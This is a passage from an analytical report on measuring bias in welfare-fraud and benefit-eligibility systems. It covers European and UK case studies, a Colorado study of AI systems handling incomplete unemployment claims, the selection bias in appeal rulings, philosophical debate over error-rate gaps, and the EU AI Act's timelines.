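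The reversal may also have come from a change in the applicants, since the model was trained on suspicious cases and now scored everyone. But a lower base rate alone would have brought back the old bias against non-Dutch applicants. Suppose reweighting had given both groups a false positive share of 15% in data with base rates of 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rates would then be 28% and 37%. If those rates stayed the same while both base rates fell to 7%, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch ones. A change in the applicants can therefore explain the reversal only if their features changed too, for example because more Dutch applicants than before had several registered addresses.

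Another Amsterdam model, which helped the city choose addresses to investigate, shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, the team first tested the model on a set that lacked a normal mix of cases with and without reports. When it shuffled old and new cases before dividing them into training and test sets, the average disparity in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16 on the team's scale. The model's overall performance didn't change.

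Chance could also plausibly explain the gap. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least 18% of the men. Testing several traits also makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance.

The way cases were labelled may also have changed. In the pilot, an enforcement employee decided whether each flagged application deserved investigation, and that decision determined whether the flag counted as wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 flags in each group are unfounded. If the employees correctly dismiss all 40 in the Dutch group but wrongly uphold ten of the 40 in the other, the records would contain 40 false positives among Dutch applicants and 30 among non-Dutch ones. The employees' prejudice against non-Dutch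 applicants would then make the model appear biased against Dutch ones. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the employees knew that the model had flagged every application they received for this check.

The low cut-off therefore best explains the extra investigations, but the cause of the reversed bias is unknown. Chance and inconsistent labels are at least as plausible as a change in the applicants. The city could have tested the labels directly by having a second reviewer check each flagged application, with some unflagged ones mixed in so that nobody knew the model's answer. The project manager asked for another 12 months of testing, which would have reduced the role of chance, but the city would have been experimenting on people who needed the money.

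### Rotterdam, Sweden and developments since

Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's welfare model, along with its source code and training data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the model ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. The city admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and it eventually suspended the system. The journalists never learned which flagged people had broken the rules, so they could show who got high scores but not how often those scores were wrong.

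In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports had data on outcomes but did not have the model. *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017 into parents who claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of these parents, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

The random cases made it possible to estimate error rates for all 977,730 applicants. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so about 429,600 applicants were men. Multiplying that number by the share of sampled men who had made mistakes gives an estimate of how many men had made mistakes overall, and subtracting those the model flagged gives the number it missed. Women made no more mistakes than men, but among applicants who had made none, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged.

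That estimate is more reliable than you might expect from such a small sample. About 460 men were in the random sample. If a fifth of them had made mistakes, the margin of error would be about 3.7 percentage points. That is 18% of the estimated share of men with mistakes, which is used to calculate recall, but less than 5% of the estimated share without mistakes, which is used to calculate the false positive rate.

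The labels were less reliable than the sampling. They covered all mistakes, whether or not the parent intended to cheat. In its separate estimates of fraud, the agency counted mistakes as intentional if an application had at least two wrongly paid days. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a four-day cut-off, about 6% would have been.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. According to IMY, the welfare agency had stopped using the model a little over a month before it replied to the inspection on 5 September. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring the model back.

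Britain kept its model for Universal Credit advances. DWP found that the model referred non-UK nationals for review 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and that referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. The model would clearly fail Amsterdam's metric, because these findings imply that the false positive share is at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals. DWP has a random sample of low-risk requests, but its assessment compares groups only by referral rate and by how often referrals were correct, so it doesn't show whose fraud the model misses. In December 2025, DWP told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews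 and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

Independent audits of working systems are still uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines five years of decisions at a public employment agency, finds comparatively few evaluations of tools that governments have deployed. In June, Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling (van Trigt, 2026).

A ban would leave the decisions to people, whose errors are no easier to measure. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis showing that the fraud unit at the UWV, the Dutch benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. To find out how much of the difference is unwarranted, somebody would have to decide a sample of those cases again without seeing the names.

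Some screening tools select people for help instead of investigation. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch benefits service still uses an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer by June 2024. The harmful error here is overlooking a parent in trouble, so an auditor would have to compare recall across groups, which requires checking parents the algorithm did not select.

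## Building a metric from the law that governs the decision

An auditor has to know what a decision is for before choosing which errors to count, and for official decisions much of that information is in the law. Domain grounding means choosing the groups, comparisons and errors in an audit based on the law and practice that govern the decision. Barale and colleagues called for this kind of work after their three methods failed to separate bias from discretion in Canadian refugee cases.

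### Unemployment benefit after a pay cut

Unemployment insurance supports workers who lose a job through no fault of their own, so people who quit often get nothing. Colorado makes an exception for some people who quit because of a pay cut. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employer that permanently cuts a worker's hourly rate from $35 to $25, citing budget constraints. The worker quits within a week. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38.

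The analyst begins with the legal test. This worker qualifies if the cut was unreasonable, she objected to it and she did not accept the new terms. To decide whether a cut was unreasonable, officials consider whether it applied to one person or to everyone in the same class, the economic conditions, the employer's finances and whether similar workers accepted it. The file contains nothing about the other workers or about whether she objected before she quit, so an official would normally have to ask. Under the legal test, the correct response to a file may therefore be to approve, deny or find out more.

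Next, the analyst lists which facts are allowed to affect the result. The size of the cut is allowed to, but the worker's race, sex, religion and skill at filling in forms are not. Claimants often don't know which facts are legally relevant, so a worker who doesn't mention that she complained to her boss may have as good a case as one who does.

This suggests which groups to compare. An analyst could compare people who file in English with people who file in Spanish. Language plays no part in the eligibility test, but it is closely linked to national origin, which discrimination law protects, and it could easily affect how complete a file is. Comparing people with and without permission to work would make less sense, because claimants must be legally able to take a job.

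The analyst then works out what each error does and to whom.

| | Approve | Deny | Ask for more facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File shows the claimant is eligible | Correct | Claimant loses income | Claimant waits for the money |
| File shows the claimant is ineligible | Overpayment, which the agency may reclaim later | Correct | Staff waste time |
| A decisive fact is missing | Possible overpayment | Claimant who may qualify loses income | Correct |

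The analyst needs labels to fill in this table. The agency's own decisions cost little to use but include its mistakes, and appeal rulings cover only people who appealed. Independent reviewers can decide a random sample of cases again, but this costs more. They will find it easier to judge whether a file is complete than whether the claimant is eligible, because checking completeness requires only the file and a list of the legal requirements. The analyst chooses a metric only after this step.

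### A tool that passes equalized odds

Suppose reviewers sort 10,000 claims in each language into the three rows, and the analyst compares their findings with an AI tool's decisions. The tool approves or denies every claim whose file is complete.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Files showing the claimant is eligible | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of these that the tool approves | 90% | 90% |
| Files showing the claimant is ineligible | 2,000 | 1,500 |
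| Share of these that the tool approves | 10% | 10% |
| Files missing a decisive fact | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of these that the tool approves | 10% | 10% |
| Share of these that the tool denies | 50% | 70% |
| Share of these on which the tool asks for more | 40% | 20% |

Equalized odds allows only two correct answers, so the analyst has to decide how to treat the incomplete files. If she drops them, the tool approves 90% of eligible and 10% of ineligible claimants in both groups, so it passes. If she counts them as ineligible because the claimants haven't proved their case, the rates are the same and the tool passes again, with every denial of an incomplete file counted as correct.

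The premature denial rate, a measure taken from the table of errors, gives a different result. It is the share of incomplete files that the tool denies without asking for more information, and it is 50% for English files and 70% for Spanish ones. Premature denials make up 20% of all English files and 42% of all Spanish files. These shares also depend on how often files are incomplete, which is more common among Spanish files. The agency could reduce the 70% only by changing how the tool handles incomplete files. It could reduce the 42% that way or by writing a better Spanish form.

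Some of these people would have turned out to be ineligible, so the analyst should report wrongful denials as a range. The tool denied 400 English and 250 Spanish claimants whose files showed they were eligible. It also denied 2,000 English and 4,200 Spanish claimants with incomplete files, and anywhere from none to all of them might have qualified. Wrongful denials therefore make up between 4% and 24% of English claims, and between 2.5% and 44.5% of Spanish ones. Because these ranges overlap, the analyst can't tell which group had the higher rate of wrongful denials.

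Calling a sample of the people whom the tool denied prematurely would greatly improve the estimates. Suppose staff call 100 of them at random from each group and find that 60 of the English speakers and 50 of the Spanish speakers qualified. The estimate becomes 16% for English speakers, with a range of about 14% to 18% allowing for chance, and 23.5% for Spanish speakers, with a range of about 19% to 28%. Spanish speakers are clearly worse off, even though the tool satisfies equalized odds.

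### The Colorado test

Real AI systems also decide cases without requesting missing facts. Afane and colleagues at Stanford worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which let them use its internal staff training guides. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance and left out one to four decisive facts in 56% of them. They therefore knew the right answer to every question, which was sometimes "inconclusive", without relying on past rulings.

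Four AI systems received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. With a standard prompt, they recognized an incomplete case only 15% of the time on average. Three of them were also tested with longer instructions, which told them to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing.

| | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, longer instructions | Incomplete cases, longer instructions |
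|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a system could decline to give one, so the 15% partly reflects the instructions. With the longer instructions, the three systems averaged 66%. But GPT 5.2, which improved the most on incomplete cases, became much worse at deciding complete ones.

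Overall accuracy can hide this tradeoff. With the standard prompt, the four systems answered between 42% and 54% of all questions correctly. A system that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 56% without paying anyone a benefit.

The kind of error matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. A system that wrongly approved the same cases would have been equally accurate, but it would have caused overpayments instead of lost income.

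The researchers' own method, SPEC, was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. One AI agent extracts a checklist of legal requirements from the guides. A second marks each requirement as satisfied, quoting the relevant passage, or as unaddressed. A third reviews that work and can overrule it, and the system decides the claim only if no critical gap remains. SPEC ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised that model's score on incomplete cases from 8% to 89%. Merging the second and third agents reduced the score to 70%, which suggests that the independent review improves accuracy considerably.

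This is good evidence that an AI system can learn to notice a missing legal fact, but the cases were simpler than real ones. Deleting a fact from a finished story leaves an obvious gap. In real files, the employer and the worker contradict each other, or it is unclear whether a fact matters. Afane and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing SPEC on actual records. They also wrote the questions and designed the method, so the method may suit these questions unusually well. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better without help.

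The answers also depend on the guides, which CDLE doesn't allow the researchers to publish. If a guide is wrong about the statute, the answer key will contain the same mistake, and outsiders will struggle to find it.

Incomplete files may be even more common in practice. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. If 87% of claims did need more facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy with the standard prompt would fall from 42% to about 18%. But officials may sometimes ask for more than they need, so 87% may not be the correct rate.

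The study doesn't compare groups of claimants, but an auditor could turn it into a fairness test by writing two versions of each case, one in fluent English and one in the English of someone still learning the language, with the same facts present and missing in both. A system that asked the fluent claimant for more information but denied the learner's claim would be treating them differently even though both have the same right to be asked.

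### Checking reasons and procedure

Auditors can apply the same checklist to decisions that people have already made. Lawyers read a sample of written decisions and mark whether each one addresses every element of the legal test. Suppose 80% of denials sent to English speakers address whether the claimant objected to the pay cut, but only 55% of those sent to Spanish speakers do. The auditor has found unequal treatment without knowing who was eligible. Two lawyers should mark each decision separately, because they may disagree about whether a vague sentence counts.

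Written reasons are weaker evidence of how somebody actually decided, and complete reasons are less informative than missing ones. An official can paste in a standard paragraph on each element, and Sadhu and colleagues found that a language model may cite an authority that has no effect on its verdict. A decision can also address every element and be wrong on all of them.

Other measures concern procedure: whether the claimant received notice in a language she reads, had a chance to answer the employer's account, and got a hearing if she was entitled to one. Base rates don't complicate these comparisons, because everyone entitled to notice should get it.

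Procedural failures can do great harm. According to Afane and colleagues, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, and many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) identifies missing explanations and appeals as a root cause of many such cases, and finds that agencies and companies have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to add these protections. One reason is that explanations and appeals require staff, and agencies often automate to save on staff.

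### Why appeals are a poor answer key

Appeal rulings are useful as labels because a more senior body has checked the first decision, but they cover only people who chose to appeal. That choice depends on money, advice and confidence as well as on the strength of the case. Suppose an agency turns down 1,000 people in each of two groups, 100 of them wrongly in each group, and the appeal body always decides correctly. People in group A usually have lawyers, who discourage hopeless appeals, while people in group B mostly act alone.

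| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 60 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 90 | 180 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The agency made exactly the same number of mistakes in both groups, but an auditor who used reversal rates would conclude that it made four times as many in group A. In general, if e is the share of refusals that are wrong, and a₍w₎ and a₍c₎ are the shares of wrong and correct refusals that people appeal, then

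reversal rate = e × a₍w₎/[e × a₍w₎ + (1 − e) × a₍c₎].

The auditor observes the reversal rate and the number of appeals, but not how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. In group A, 850 people didn't appeal. If all those refusals were correct, the agency's error rate is 6%, and if all were wrong, it is 91%. In group B, the rate is between 2% and 82%. To narrow these ranges, the auditor needs people who apply the appeal body's standards to decide a random sample of the unappealed refusals again.

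The direction of the selection also depends on the area of law. In American unemployment cases, employers can appeal an award, so some wrong approvals get corrected too. Where only the claimant can appeal, reversals reveal only wrong refusals.

### What a gap in errors means

Even with perfect labels, people disagree about whether unequal errors are unfair. The law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) separates questions about what to believe from questions about what to do. If a high COMPAS score means the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants, a judge knows what to believe about a person with that score. But fairness usually concerns how we treat people, so Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy is the wrong kind of measure.

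Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data on COMPAS, this ratio is 1.5 for black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. The tool therefore overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it for black defendants, and the reverse was true for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data contain bias or that the tool is adding to an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself.

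The ratio needs a careful definition because Hellman's abstract compares false positives with false negatives, but the introduction at one point compares their rates, and the two versions can disagree. The welfare tool at the start of this report made 40 errors of each kind in group A and 80 of each kind in group B, so the ratio of error counts is 1 in both groups. The ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 0.25 for A and 0.67 for B.

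Hellman thinks the best remedy is a more accurate tool, even if it must use race to decide which other facts to rely on. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. A tool that ignored race would then count unstable housing against both groups. Hellman argues that American law permits this use of race more often than developers assume.

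The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in a 2021 article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* that unequal error rates do not show that a prediction is unfair, even when the prediction is perfectly informed. He imagines people in two rooms who each hold a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Suppose the first room has twelve coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance, and the second has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance.

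On average, each room produces ten heads and ten tails. In the first room, the program wrongly predicts heads three times and tails once. In the second, it makes four mistakes of each kind. Its false positive rate is 30% in the first room and 40% in the second, its false negative rate is 10% in the first and 40% in the second, and Hellman's ratio is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Yet the program has treated every coin-holder correctly, using the best information anyone could have. The metrics differ between the rooms only because the coins in the second room are harder to predict. Of the usual group metrics, the program satisfies only calibration.

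Like Corbett-Davies and Goel's similar argument about judges, this one has less force against using an error gap as a reason to investigate, which is the only use Hellman claims for it. The example also differs from official decisions. The true probability is printed on each coin, but an agency doesn't know it for a benefit claim. The people in the two rooms have no right to a particular prediction, whereas a worker who meets the legal test is entitled to the money, so the agency has failed her if it denies her claim, even if its guess was reasonable. An agency that finds one group's claims harder to assess can also gather more information, which the program cannot do with coins.

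Narayanan thinks that both sides focus too narrowly on the algorithm. Its statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so researchers should ask how to design the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", including its staff, forms and appeals. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they haven't committed, or to scores that defendants can't challenge.

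In Kentucky, a risk tool for bail had an effect that an audit of the algorithm alone would miss. After the state introduced the tool, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Research that Narayanan cites found that the tool itself was no more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties, while release increased by similar amounts for black and white defendants in the same county.

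Narayanan also recommends measuring how much each error harms people, and cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson in which respondents chose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. Researchers could similarly ask claimants how many weeks of delay they would accept to avoid a given risk of wrongful denial.

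Domain grounding answers part of Narayanan's criticism because it includes the forms and the appeals, but it doesn't assess whether the law itself is fair. If Colorado's rule on pay cuts is too harsh, an agency that applies it evenly and gives perfect notice can still do well on every measure in this section.

### The case for standard metrics

Custom metrics take time to build. Afane and colleagues needed a partnership with a state agency and a thorough review of its training materials to write 250 questions on one benefit in one state. An auditor can compute grant rates for all 50 states in an afternoon if the states keep the data. A simple test used this year may protect more people than a better one still being designed.

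Custom metrics are also hard to compare. If Colorado reports premature denials and its neighbour reports reversals on appeal, legislators cannot tell which state treats Spanish speakers worse. Researchers could compare COMPAS with other tools, and with judges, partly because everyone could calculate the same few rates.

The most serious objection is that agencies could choose the metric that makes them look good. An agency that wanted a low premature denial rate could have its tool request more documents from every claimant. The rate would fall to zero, but claimants with complete files would wait longer for no reason. The agency could also tell its reviewers to treat a missing fact as unimportant, so that incomplete files are counted as complete.

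Standard metrics don't prevent this kind of behaviour either. Narayanan describes hiring software companies that advertise passing bias audits but have never, as far as he knows, allowed independent tests of whether their products predict job performance. The best protection is probably to have outsiders choose the measures and publish them before anyone sees the results, and to report delays and plain grant rates alongside them. In the invented example, that would reveal the tool that asks everybody for more documents.

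Fixing the measures in advance can force an agency to choose them before it knows its own priorities. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and that they discover what they prefer only by comparing actual policies. An agency may not know how much delay it would accept to avoid a wrongful denial until it sees figures for both. It could use a pilot to choose the metric and then audit a fresh set of cases, but this would add time to an already slow method.

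### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will leave much of this choice to developers. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial summary, lists migration, justice and essential services among the eight areas where systems can qualify. Public benefits come under essential services. The European Commission's guidance *Essential Services* treats a system as high-risk if it recommends whether someone should get unemployment benefit, even if a case handler decides. A system that flags benefit applications for fraud checks is also high-risk.

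In the courts, the high-risk category includes systems that draft rulings or suggest how the law applies to the facts of a case. But according to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a tool can be exempt if it only compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts that the draft doesn't address. A checklist like SPEC's could therefore avoid the high-risk rules if it only identified gaps after the judge had written the decision, but not if it also proposed a ruling.

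Two articles of the Act matter most for fairness metrics. The first, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces, requires developers to state what their data are supposed to measure, look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. The data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Recital 67, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, also applies this standard to labels. Developers can at least try to meet it for undeclared income, but for asylum they would first have to decide what counts as an error in a label.

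The second, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and requires developers to state their accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies a parity metric or sets a maximum gap between groups, so a developer could report equalized odds, premature denials or a less demanding metric.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

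| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers and users of AI systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk rules for benefits, migration and justice, including Articles 10 and 15 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for public authorities' systems already in use by then, if their design doesn't change significantly | Compliance due by 2 August 2030 |

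The permission to use sensitive data removes one obstacle to audits, but it applies only if the check can't be done with other data, nobody else is given access to the sensitive data, and that data is deleted afterwards. Organisations that only use a high-risk system, such as most welfare offices, may carry out these checks but don't have to.

Technical standards may eventually give more guidance on how to measure bias. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers who follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Until the high-risk rules apply, agencies are still subject to discrimination and data protection law. But a city that introduces a welfare-fraud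 tool in November 2027 and does not change its design will have until August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements on bias and accuracy.
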